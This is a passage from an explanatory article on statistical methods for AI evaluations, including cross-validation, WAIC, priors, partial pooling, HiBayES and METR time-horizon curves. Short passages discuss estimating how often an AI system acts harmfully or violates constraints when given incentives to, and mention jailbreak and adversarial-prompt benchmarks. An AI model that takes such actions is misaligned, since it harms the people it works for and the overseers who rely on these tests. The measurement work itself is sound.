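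With few runs, the choice between the two proper scores can matter. The log score has no lower limit. One outcome to which the model gave a probability of 0.001 lowers it by 6.9 units, as much as ten predictions of 0.5. The Brier score of one run can't exceed 1, so a single surprise has less effect, but the Brier score is also less effective at exposing a model that rules out things that happen.

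Some evaluators care only about one number from the model, such as the time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian use a score that tests that number directly. For the horizon at an 80% success rate, the score adds a penalty of 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. Because this score is noisy at any single success rate, they average it over rates within five percentage points of the chosen one.

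Evaluators also have to decide how much weight each run gets. Dividing a run's weight by the number of runs of the same task weights all tasks equally, and dividing again by the number of tasks in the family weights all families equally. A large family of similar tasks can dominate the score when tasks are weighted equally, so Nguyen and Fithian report results under both weightings and under METR's compromise, which divides by the square root of the number of tasks in the family instead.

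### WAIC and approximate leave-one-out scores

Refitting a model for every held-out part can be slow, so statisticians have developed ways to estimate the same score from a single fit. Akaike's criterion does this for models fitted by maximum likelihood by deducting one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. Bayesian models need a different calculation because they give a posterior, a probability distribution over parameter values, instead of one best value.

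The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) uses the probability of each observation at many parameter values drawn from the posterior. For each observation, the evaluator averages these probabilities and takes the logarithm, then subtracts the variance of the log-probability across the draws. The sum over all observations estimates the log score on new data. The variances add up to an effective number of parameters, which can be far below the actual number if the prior or the data tie the parameters together. Some software multiplies the result by −2, as Akaike did.

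The ten-task example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the evaluator starts from a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After seven successes in ten, the shared-rate model predicts success with probability 8/12. The results and scores are:

| | Shared rate | One rate per task |
|---|---|---|
| Log score on the observed runs | −6.13 | −4.05 |
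| WAIC deduction | 0.91 | 2.50 |
| WAIC estimate for new runs | −7.05 | −6.55 |
| Exact leave-one-out score | −7.06 | −6.93 |
| True expected log score on a repeat | −6.13 | −6.97 |

Both methods rank the per-task model first, although the shared rate would predict a repeat better. The gap between the models is 0.5 on WAIC and 0.13 on the leave-one-out score, both far smaller than the standard error of about 1.3. Vehtari and colleagues calculate this standard error by taking the difference between the two models' scores for each observation, then multiplying the standard deviation of these differences by √n. Ten runs are too few to show which model predicts better, and an evaluator who looked only at the ranking would have picked the wrong one.

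WAIC also deducts too little from the per-task model's score, since the real gap between the model's fit and its predictions is 2.9. Vehtari and colleagues warn that the deduction can be much too small when priors are weak. In their simulations, WAIC became unreliable once the variance for any single observation exceeded 0.4.

They prefer an approximate leave-one-out score, which is also available from a single fit. The probability of observation i under a model fitted without it is roughly

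1 / (average over the draws of 1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a draw gives to observation i. The formula gives more weight to the parameter values that the observation speaks against, because these would be more plausible if the observation were missing. For a study of radon in 919 houses, the approximation took less than five seconds, while refitting the model 919 times took more than 20 hours.

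The formula becomes unreliable if a few draws give the observation a tiny probability, because they dominate the average. Vehtari and colleagues fit a Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest 20% of the weights and replace those weights with smoother values from the curve. The curve's shape parameter, k, indicates how reliable the estimate is. The estimate is dependable when k is below 0.5 and works well in practice up to 0.7. If k is above 0.7, the evaluator should refit the model without that observation, or switch to ordinary cross-validation if many observations have high k values.

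A high k can also indicate a fault in the model. In one model of leukaemia patients' survival, which used white blood cell count as a predictor, one patient had a k above 1, and the estimate did not stabilise with more draws. When the model used the logarithm of the count instead, the typical error of the approximation fell from 1.33 to 0.18.

Even a difference several times its standard error may come from a few observations. Vehtari and colleagues compared two models of whether Bangladeshi households with arsenic in their wells would switch to a neighbour's well. The better model led by 16.4, with a standard error of 4.4. Plotting the difference for each household showed that it came from 10 to 15 households that had high arsenic levels but did not want to switch. In an AI evaluation, the same plot would show whether one model's lead comes from two or three unusual tasks.

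Evaluators who use these shortcuts still have to choose what to hold out, because WAIC and the approximate leave-one-out score both require them to decide what counts as a separate piece of data. Luettgau and colleagues used WAIC to compare three models of 11,650 runs on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. The model that scored best let success rates vary more than a simple binomial model does and included the AI system's level of reasoning effort. All three models include a separate effect for each task, so the comparison shows which one best predicts further attempts at GAIA's tasks, not which one best predicts results on new tasks. To test predictions for new tasks, an evaluator could treat all the runs of a task as one piece, but Vehtari and colleagues expect the approximations to get worse as pieces grow, in which case the evaluator has to refit the models instead.

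Leave-one-out scores can also be too harsh. Suppose an AI system passes tasks of 1, 2 and 8 minutes and fails tasks of 4, 16 and 32 minutes. METR's curve fits these results with a finite slope of about 1.2 and a time horizon of 5.7 minutes. Without the 8-minute task, every success is on a shorter task than every failure, so the refitted curve drops vertically somewhere between 2 and 4 minutes. It gives success at 8 minutes a probability of zero, which makes the leave-one-out score minus infinity. Vehtari and colleagues describe this failure for models with flat priors and sparse data, and note that the curve fitted to all the data would never make such an extreme prediction.

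### Parameter recovery and model recovery

Cross-validation can show whether a model's predictions are accurate, but not whether its estimated parameters are. Parameter recovery tests the estimates on simulated data with known parameters. The evaluator picks parameter values, simulates a table of results from them, fits the model to that table and compares the estimates with the chosen values. Repeating this many times gives the typical error of each estimate. This requires no runs of an AI system, so the evaluator can do it before running the evaluation.

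The AI system in the earlier example has planning ability u = 0 and coding ability v = 0.85. It succeeds half the time on tasks that need only planning and 70% of the time on tasks that need both skills. If an evaluator plans ten independent runs of each kind, the case is simple enough to calculate the simulation's results exactly. The estimate of v has the wrong sign in 12% of simulated evaluations and is exactly zero in another 12%. The approximate standard error is 0.94, which is larger than v. It falls to 0.30 with 100 runs of each kind, and reducing it to 0.2 would take about 220 of each.

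If every task needed both skills equally, parameter recovery would reveal the problem immediately, because estimates of u would follow the prior or the software's starting point regardless of the value the evaluator had used in the simulation.

Model recovery tests whether a selection method can find the right model. The evaluator simulates data from each candidate model in turn, fits all the candidates to every simulated dataset, and counts how often the method selects the one that generated the data. In an example with two kinds of task, one candidate has a single success rate for both kinds and the other has a separate rate for each. When the true rates are 0.5 and 0.7 and there are ten runs of each kind, Akaike's criterion selects the correct two-rate model only 35% of the time. Reaching 90% takes about 85 runs of each kind.

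When both kinds of task have the same rate, the criterion wrongly picks two rates in about 16% of large simulated evaluations, and adding runs does not lower this figure. Sivula and colleagues discuss a similar result that Jun Shao published in 1993 for leave-one-out cross-validation in linear models. However large the sample, there is still some chance of picking a model with unnecessary terms. These terms do little harm to predictions, because their estimates are close to zero in a large sample, but they matter to someone who reads the selected model as evidence that the AI system has two separate abilities.

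A simulation should have the planned number of runs per task, the same gaps in the table as the real evaluation, and a plausible correlation between repeats. If the evaluator simulates independent runs but the real ones are correlated, the simulation will overstate how well the statistical model recovers the true values. Good recovery also doesn't show that the AI system behaves as the statistical model assumes.

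### Posterior predictive checks

In a posterior predictive check, the evaluator also simulates data from the fitted model, but with parameter values drawn from the posterior for the real results. The evaluator then compares many simulated tables with the real one on some feature, such as the success rate on long tasks. If the real value lies far outside the simulated range, the model does not capture that feature. Nguyen and Fithian's count of unanimous sets of runs is a similar check, although it uses one fitted curve instead of draws from a posterior.

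Passing such a check is weak evidence against overfitting, because the evaluator compares the model with the same results it was fitted to. The per-task model fitted by maximum likelihood is the extreme case. Its rates are all 0 or 1, so every simulated table is identical to the real one, and the model passes any such check even though it would predict a repeat of the evaluation badly.

The check can also miss real faults when runs are few. Suppose an evaluator runs five tasks twice each and fits a shared success rate of 0.5. If every task does have that success rate, the two runs of a task agree half the time. Four or more of the five pairs would then agree by chance in 19% of cases, so the check would not flag that result. The evaluator would not have much reason to doubt the shared rate unless all five pairs agreed, which would happen by chance in 3% of cases.

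### Warning signs in a fit

Even before any formal test, an estimate at the edge of its possible range can be a sign of overfitting. Examples are a success rate of exactly 1, a slope in the hundreds, or a variance between tasks of exactly zero. Zero variance would mean that all tasks are equally hard, which is rarely believable, but a small table of results can produce that estimate by chance.

Fits that do not converge are another. With maximum likelihood, the software may stop at its iteration limit, or give different estimates from different starting points. Bayesian software usually explores the posterior with several independent chains of random draws. Luettgau and colleagues look for:

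- divergences, which are steps where the sampling algorithm has broken down; there should be almost none
- the R-hat statistic, which compares the chains with one another and should be close to 1 for every parameter
- the effective number of draws, which should be at least as high as the number drawn per chain
- plots of the chains, which should look like dense noise with no drift.

The effective number of draws describes the computation and is unrelated to the effective number of runs. Convergence means only that the software has found the posterior, so an overfitted model can still converge. Failed convergence, however, often means that the data don't determine some of the parameters.

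The evaluator can also drop one task at a time and refit. In the example with six tasks, the time horizon moves from 5.7 minutes to between 2 and 4 without the 8-minute task, and to between 8 and 16 without the 4-minute task. An estimate that shifts that far when one task is dropped depends heavily on that task. Small shifts are less reassuring if the table has several tasks from the same family, because the remaining ones may keep the estimate from moving, so it is worth also dropping whole families.

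### Noisy scores and too many candidates

With small samples, cross-validation scores and their standard errors are both unreliable. The usual standard error formula treats the scores of the held-out observations as independent, but every observation helps to fit the models that predict the others. Sivula and colleagues cite a 2004 proof that no formula for the variance is unbiased in general.

One study compared two regression models, one of which had an extra predictor, on simulated data. It used 2,000 data sets for each of many settings, with between 16 and 1,024 observations per data set. The standard error of the estimated difference between the models was usually too small when the sample was small or the extra predictor had little effect. Outliers could bias the estimated difference itself. According to the study, standard errors from fewer than about 100 observations are less reliable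 even when the models differ clearly, and small differences need more data than that.

When the extra predictor had no effect, the estimated and true differences were negatively correlated, so the larger model tended to look best in the data sets where it would predict new data worst. An accidental pattern in the data pulls the predictor's coefficient away from zero, and the held-out observations share that pattern because it runs through the whole data set.

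Sivula and colleagues point out that choosing the wrong one of two models with similar predictions reduces predictive accuracy only slightly. They suggest examining the posterior of the extra term to understand how the models differ, and averaging their predictions if no model is clearly best. The posterior is more useful than averaging for an evaluator who wants to know whether an AI system has a certain preference, because it shows the size of the effect, which is what the evaluator is trying to find.

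Noise in cross-validation scores does more damage when there are many candidate models. Suppose 100 models predict equally well, and the errors in their scores are independent with a standard deviation of 5. The best score will then be about 12.5 units too high on average, because it is the highest of 100. In practice the errors are usually correlated, since all the models use the same data, and this makes the effect smaller. But if an evaluator has rated tasks on 40 features and lets software choose which ones to include, there are over a trillion possible models.

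Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, used simulated and real data to measure this kind of overfitting in choosing predictors for regression or classification. When data were scarce, picking the model with the best cross-validation score or WAIC gave highly variable results and often selected a model that predicted much worse than the best available. The selected model's score also substantially overestimated its predictive performance. The problem may be negligible with only a few candidates, so comparing four models, as Nguyen and Fithian did, carries much less risk than an automated search.

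Averaging over all the candidate models generally gave better predictions in those experiments than choosing one. If the evaluator needs a simpler model, Piironen and Vehtari recommend fitting the full model first and then looking for a smaller one that closely reproduces its predictions. This overfits less because the full model's predictions are less noisy than the raw outcomes.

They also recommend a second layer of cross-validation outside the search. The evaluator sets some data aside, runs the whole search on the rest, including any inner cross-validation, and scores only the chosen model on the part set aside. With METR's table, this could mean searching on 63 families and testing on the other 16. The test score is free of selection bias as long as the evaluator uses it only once, but with 16 families it will be very noisy, and the search has a fifth less data.

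## What priors and pooling add

In the six-task example, where an AI system passed the three shortest tasks and failed the three longest, the maximum likelihood slope was infinite. An evaluator can get a finite slope by adding a penalty to the fit. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood ℓ(θ) alone, the software maximises

ℓ(θ) − θ²/(2s²)

where θ is the parameter and s controls how strong the penalty is. Large values of θ now cost something, and a smaller s makes them cost more.

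A prior modifies the likelihood in the same way. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, so its logarithm is the log-likelihood plus the logarithm of the prior, plus a constant. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s, its logarithm is the penalty above, −θ²/(2s²), plus a constant. The penalised estimate is therefore the peak of the posterior. Plain maximum likelihood corresponds to a flat prior. A penalised fit gives only the peak, while a Bayesian analysis uses the whole posterior, including its width.

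In the six-task example, this penalty gives a slope estimate of 1.1 if s is 1, 1.9 if s is 2 and 3.7 if s is 5. The time horizon stays at 5.7 minutes because the results are symmetric. The six results make very shallow slopes unlikely but are almost no evidence against steep ones, so the evaluator's choice of s largely determines the slope. Penalties are also easy to get wrong, and METR had to correct an error in the penalty it used for its time-horizon curves.

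For a single success rate, the usual prior is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) acts like a imaginary successes and b imaginary failures, so after k successes in n runs the posterior mean is

(a + k)/(a + b + n)

The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so the shared-rate model in the ten-task example predicted success with probability 8/12 after seven successes in ten.

### Partial pooling

A prior needs a centre and a width. If an evaluation covers several related groups of tasks, the evaluator can estimate both from the results, because the groups show what success rates are typical and how much they vary. The estimate for each group is then a weighted average:

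estimate = w × (the group's own average) + (1 − w) × (the overall average)

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across groups, σ² is the variance of a single run around its group's rate, and n is the number of runs in the group. A group's own results get more weight if it has many runs or if the true rates differ a lot across groups.

Suppose an AI system attempts tasks from three groups, with each run on a different task. Let σ² be 0.24, which is about right for success rates near 0.6. Let τ² be 0.03, so that true rates typically differ from the average by about 0.17. The weight is then n/(n + 8).

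| Task group | Successes | Own average | Weight w | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 28 of 40 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Web browsing | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Planning | 0 of 2 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The overall average, weighted by each group's w, is 0.54. The estimate for coding barely changes, but two failures are so little evidence about planning that its estimate comes mostly from the other groups.

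This weight minimises the expected squared error, which is σ²/n for a group's own average and τ² for the overall average, if the evaluator knows the overall average exactly. For planning, these errors are 0.12 and 0.03, and the pooled estimate has an error of 0.024. For coding, pooling only reduces the error of the group's own average from 0.006 to 0.005. Nearly all the benefit goes to the groups with few runs.

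Partial pooling gives every group the overall average if τ² is zero and lets each group keep its own average if τ² is very large, so it lies between the shared-rate and per-task models of the ten-task example. To decide how much to pool, the evaluator has to separate real differences from luck, as Milletarì and Kundu do with their variances v and q. One run per task is not enough to do this.

### HiBayES

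AISI's HiBayES applies partial pooling at several levels. It models the log-odds of success as a sum of effects, such as those for the AI system, domain and task, and draws the effects at each level from a common distribution. It estimates the spread of each distribution together with the model's other parameters.

Luettgau and colleagues first applied the hierarchical model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rates were 0.47 for coding (95% interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 for reasoning (0.83 to 0.85). A plain average over all the questions would be about 0.78, because most of them are reasoning questions. The model's estimate of the overall level is midway between the two domains, which is a better summary if both domains matter equally.

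A 95% interval is about four standard errors wide, twice as wide as an error bar of one standard error each way. The HiBayES paper argues that conventional error bars are too narrow, but it compares its 95% intervals with the standard errors of the raw averages. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding questions would run from 0.44 to 0.50, almost the same as the one from HiBayES, because pooling changes very little with this many questions.

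The more important claim is that HiBayES gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The weighted average above is a sound but limited argument for this, and the evidence is weaker. All three worked cases have hundreds or thousands of observations for each AI system. Even GAIA, which Luettgau and colleagues describe as low in data, has ten runs per task and 11,650 in total. They do not reduce the data to 20 points in any of the cases or compare the estimates with a known true value.

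Their priors would also matter far more at that size. In the coding and reasoning case, the prior puts 95% of its weight on a spread between domains of less than 0.2 in log-odds. The two domains were about 1.8 apart, and there were thousands of answers, which was enough data to override the prior. With ten runs per domain, success rates near 0.5 and a spread of 0.1, each domain's own results would get a weight of about 2%. An evaluator who used this prior in a small evaluation would probably report that the AI system was about equally good at both.

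As part of the framework, Luettgau and colleagues recommend beta-binomial models for agents because agents either always succeeded or always failed on most GAIA tasks. Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* supports this recommendation, reporting that a beta-binomial model fit much better on AIME 2025, a mathematics benchmark, and Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

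### Four methods compared

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compared hierarchical Bayesian models with the ordinary confidence interval, which treats all results as independent, and with two kinds of bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the observed results. An item-level bootstrap draws single questions, and a cluster bootstrap draws whole groups of related results.

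On question-answering benchmarks, the methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates of performance, which could make two AI systems look different when they were not. The hierarchical models were less biased. On the agent benchmark, where the comparison also varied the amount of data, the hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates of the four methods, while the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially as the data shrank. The hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as the cluster bootstrap's.

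This comparison comes closer to testing the low-data claim than anything in the original HiBayES work, but stable estimates can still be inaccurate. A method that ignored the results and always returned the mean of its prior would be perfectly stable. The comparison is probably not independent either. It releases its models as part of HiBayES, and the programme of the 2026 ICML workshop *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* lists the five people who wrote the HiBayES paper among its contributors.

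In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray built a hierarchical model for tests of how well AI systems resist adversarial prompts. The model groups similar prompts into clusters. With limited data, its mean absolute error was between 4% and 73% lower than that of the methods it was meant to correct. This wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark.

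An evaluator can also account for the grouping without a prior. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated evaluations of computer-use agents and checked how often 95% intervals for the overall score contained the true value. When the bootstrap resampled only the repeated runs, the intervals contained it 17% of the time. Resampling the environment configurations as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the scenarios too raised it to 95%. Accounting for the grouping correctly may therefore be enough for a reliable error bar on an overall score, but it doesn't improve the estimate for a group with two runs, which is where pooling helps.

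### What to run next, and when to stop

A posterior can also guide an evaluation in progress. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give every prompt its own beta prior, with no pooling between prompts, and update it after each run. They estimate the number of prompts whose success rate exceeds some threshold. Before each run, the method calculates which prompt is expected to reduce the variance of that number the most.

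Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the priors are uniform. The model succeeded in all five runs of one task and in three of five runs of another. The probability that the true rate exceeds 0.5 is 98% for the first task and 66% for the second. One more run of the second would reduce the variance by 0.018 on average, about 50 times as much as one more run of the first, so the method runs the second task again.

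Kher and colleagues found that concentrating runs on the more informative test items took 43% to 44% fewer runs on average than spreading them evenly, on 15 household tasks in a simulated environment and 27 GAIA questions. It saved few runs on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the AI system refused nearly all of them in the same way, so no request was much more informative than another.

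*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI tool that pools across questions. It stops testing a question, or a group of questions, when the posterior interval is narrow enough. A fallback rule stops testing if the interval has almost stopped shrinking. In nine test settings, each with about 200 questions and ten runs per question, optstop would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. The resulting scores differed from the scores from all planned runs by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

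These savings come from evaluations with about 2,000 planned runs and a target interval width of 0.05. Twenty independent runs at a success rate near 0.5 leave an interval about 0.45 wide, so a small evaluation has few runs to save. In simulations with known true values, Pilditch also found that 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, which he attributes to the limited sample and not to a fault in the model. An evaluator who stops as soon as such an interval looks narrow will therefore be overconfident more often than the nominal 94% would imply.

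Stopping early is riskiest when the outcome is rare, because a run of failures looks like a precise estimate of zero. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is.

### When the prior supplies the answer

Suppose an evaluator runs an AI system three times in a scenario that gives it an incentive to act harmfully, and it never does. The posterior mean probability of a harmful action on the next run is 0.20, 0.125 or about 0.01, depending on which of three common-looking priors the evaluator chose.

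| Prior | Prior mean | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit before | 95% upper limit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.01 | 0.0097 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

If an AI system does nothing harmful in three runs, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful behaviour is 0.63. This limit uses no prior. It is the rate p at which three clean runs would have a 5% probability, found by solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05. Three clean runs are therefore compatible with a system that does the harmful thing more often than not.

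The reassuring estimate in the last row of the table is almost exactly what the evaluator believed before the first run. A report that gave only that estimate, "a rate of about 1%, and very likely below 3%", would present an assumption as a finding.

A Beta(1, 99) prior can be reasonable. It is the posterior from a uniform prior after 98 clean runs, and if the evaluator has those runs from the same AI system in comparable conditions, using them is better than ignoring them. With a new AI system or scenario, someone has to argue that the old runs still apply, and three new runs are far too few to test that argument.

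Priors matter less as clean runs accumulate. After 40, the three posterior means are 0.024, 0.012 and 0.007, so the largest is about three times the smallest instead of twenty. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 40 scenarios. The bootstrap interval contained only zero, because resampling 40 clean results can never produce a failure. The paper therefore adds an exact upper limit of 8.8% on the failure rate, the top of a two-sided 95% interval.

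Avoiding priors doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations of 15 yes-or-no results in which 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true rate only 69% of the time. Wilson intervals, which come from a standard formula for success rates that stays sensible near 0 and 1, contained it 96% of the time. For a single rate, it is useful to report a Wilson or exact interval alongside any posterior.

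Results from other AI systems can also serve as prior knowledge. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI systems ten times on each of 50 questions, then used the results to place new systems between them. The most likely position still had a probability of at least 65% with 20 questions, but this fell below 50% with ten or fewer. The method assumes that a system placed between two reference systems has a success rate halfway between theirs on each question. That assumption may fail for a system with an unusual mix of strengths, and all the new systems came from other developers.

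### Checking the prior

An evaluator can check a prior before collecting any results. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, which means simulating results from the prior and asking whether they look plausible. This often catches priors that only appear neutral. For example, a normal prior on the log-odds with a standard deviation of 10 puts about 65% of its weight on success rates below 1% or above 99%. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the default in optstop, it puts about 0.2% there.

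The simplest check after fitting a model is to refit it with other priors that a reasonable colleague might have chosen. The evaluator should check whether the conclusion that matters changes, since some conclusions can hold even when the estimates change. In the example of three clean runs, none of the three priors supports a confident claim that the rate is below 1%, but the estimate could be 1% or 20% depending on the prior. The spread between groups needs the same check as the averages. In the three-group example, lowering τ² from 0.03 to 0.0075 raises the estimate for planning from 0.43 to 0.57, and raising τ² to 0.12 lowers the estimate to 0.24.

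The evaluator should also compare each posterior with its prior. With the uniform prior, three clean runs reduce the standard deviation by 43%. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, they reduce it by 3%, a sign that the runs had almost no influence.

The GAIA analysis in HiBayES estimates an effect of reasoning effort for each AI system. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview, the estimated effects could not be distinguished from zero. Luettgau and colleagues had tested both systems at only one level of effort, so the results could not have shown an effect of changing it, and the prior for that effect is centred on zero. They say the result fits how they tested these systems, but a reader who saw only the plot of estimates could take it as evidence that extra reasoning doesn't help.

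Comparing each parameter's posterior with its prior can miss this problem. In the model where every task needs planning ability u and coding ability v equally, the runs measure only the sum u + v. If both abilities have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then after 7,000 successes in 10,000 runs the posterior for u has a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Because this is narrower than the prior, an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the runs measured planning ability on its own. The evaluator has to look at the difference u − v, whose standard deviation stays at 1.41, to see that the split between the abilities comes entirely from the prior.

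### What pooling can hide

Pooling reduces the average error across groups, but it can make the estimate for an individual group worse. If the AI system in the three-group example cannot plan, the planning group's own average of zero was right and the pooled estimate of 0.43 is badly wrong. With the overall average held at 0.54, the planning estimate would fall below 0.1 only after 36 failures in a row.

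Pooling has a serious drawback in safety testing because it can obscure the exceptions evaluators are often looking for. If an AI system behaves well in most settings and badly in one, pooling across settings pulls the bad result towards the good ones. Pooling across systems likewise pulls an unusual system's results towards those of the others. Pilditch warns that coarse groups can hide differences in performance, and that pooling can make intervals miss the true value when that value is close to 0% or 100%. He generally recommends a separate group for each combination of AI system and task, which needs more runs.

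Relying only on raw averages is the opposite mistake, and it is also common. If an evaluator tests 30 settings twice each, some will look alarming by luck. Pooling is a good default for estimating many rates, or for predicting performance on a new group from the same population. To find exceptions, the evaluator should report the raw counts next to the pooled estimates and do more runs wherever the two differ greatly. A distribution with heavier tails than the normal also helps, because outlying groups are less surprising under it and their estimates are pulled less toward the rest.

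The other weakness is the estimate of τ². Because τ² measures variation between groups, how well it can be estimated depends on the number of groups, however many runs each has. A standard estimate, based on how far the averages of the three groups differ beyond what chance would produce, gives τ² ≈ 0.04. If one of the two planning runs had succeeded, a change to one run out of 50, the same calculation would give zero, and all three groups would get the same estimate of 0.66 instead of being partially pooled. A full Bayesian analysis avoids this jump by averaging over plausible values of τ², but with only three groups, the prior on τ² strongly affects which values are plausible.

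Evaluators can sometimes estimate τ² from other studies. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* reanalyses METR's randomised trial of how AI tools affect programmers' speed. A single trial cannot show how much results would vary between trials, so the analysis estimates that variation from collections of earlier meta-analyses, including 276 from Cochrane, and uses the estimate as a prior. However, Cochrane reviews cover medical research, and results could vary more between trials of AI tools than between trials of medical treatments.

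## Success curves over task length

METR fits a separate success curve to each AI system, so a system's time horizon depends only on its own runs. Two reanalyses in 2026 found that curves with shared parameters predict held-out data from METR's tasks better. The reanalyses also show how much a reported time horizon, such as 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, depends on the curve the evaluator chooses.

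### The curve and its data

Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, writes the two-parameter curve with the 50% time horizon h in place of a, the general level of success:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b × (log₂(h) − log₂(t))

As before, p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The slope b is how much the log-odds of success drop each time the task length doubles. Each AI system has its own h and b.

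The 50% horizon h and the slope b determine every other horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter than h by 1.39/b doublings, because the log-odds of an 80% chance are 1.39. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon when Barry wrote, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These differ by 3.4 doublings, so its slope was about 0.41. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, warns that the 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measurement. If an AI system improves on tasks that it rarely solves, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall.

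Each AI system typically attempts each of METR's roughly 230 tasks eight times, giving about 1,800 runs to estimate the success curve's two parameters. The runs provide limited information despite their number, because repeated runs of a task mostly agree, tasks in a family resemble one another, and most of the tasks are far shorter than the horizons of recent systems.

The data are sparsest for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours.

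METR computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks, then runs. The additional long tasks lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes from extending the curve past the data.

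In November 2026, METR published a newer capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The analyses below all use the earlier suites.

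### A penalty that flattened the curves

Until March 2026, METR's software fitted each curve by maximising the log-likelihood minus a penalty proportional to the square of the slope. This is equivalent to a normal prior on the slope, centred on zero. A slope of zero would mean that a ten-hour task is no harder for an AI system than a two-minute one. The runs are strong evidence against this, but the penalty still made every fitted curve slightly too flat.

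A flatter curve still has to match the AI system's average success rate, so it pivots around a point in the middle of the data, which changes the horizon. Suppose a strong system's curve passes through 70% at two hours. If the slope falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the 50% horizon rises from 5.3 hours to 6.5, and the 80% horizon falls from 64 minutes to 57. For a weaker system whose curve passes through 30% at two hours, the same change lowers the 50% horizon from 45 minutes to 37.

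Barry found that the penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong systems in METR's results, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

The error was small compared with METR's confidence intervals, but those intervals could not have revealed it. METR applied the same penalised fit to every bootstrap sample, so the bootstrap measured the estimate's variability but not its upward bias.

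### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

Barry also tested what happens if Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

A handful of failures on trivial tasks can push the 50% point hours further out, because the log-likelihood heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. If a curve predicts 99.9% success and the system succeeds 90% of the time, the average log-likelihood per run is −0.69, about the same as for a prediction of 50%. A flatter curve avoids this penalty by predicting a few failures on easy tasks. It also predicts more successes on very long tasks, and few results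 count against that prediction because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours.

Only Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, probably because it was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. A weaker system has many tasks on both sides of its horizon, and they keep the 50% point in place when the slope changes.

This problem comes from a curve that is too rigid, which is the opposite of the usual cause of overfitting. METR's two parameters have to describe both how reliable the system is on easy tasks and how quickly its performance declines on harder ones. Barry tried about ten alternatives. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, and others use curves that approach 100% more slowly. Some minimise squared error, which reduces the influence of a single surprising failure, and a few, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length, assume no particular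 formula.

For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable alternatives to METR's curve give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 2. Across recent systems, the alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of the shifts are in these directions, which suggests that METR's curve is biased for these systems.

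### One slope for all AI systems

To compare the alternatives, Barry removed one AI system's runs on one task family, refitted the curve, and scored its predictions for the removed runs. He repeated this for every combination of system and family. The best predictions, on both squared error and log score, came from a version of METR's curve in which every system has its own horizon but all systems share one slope.

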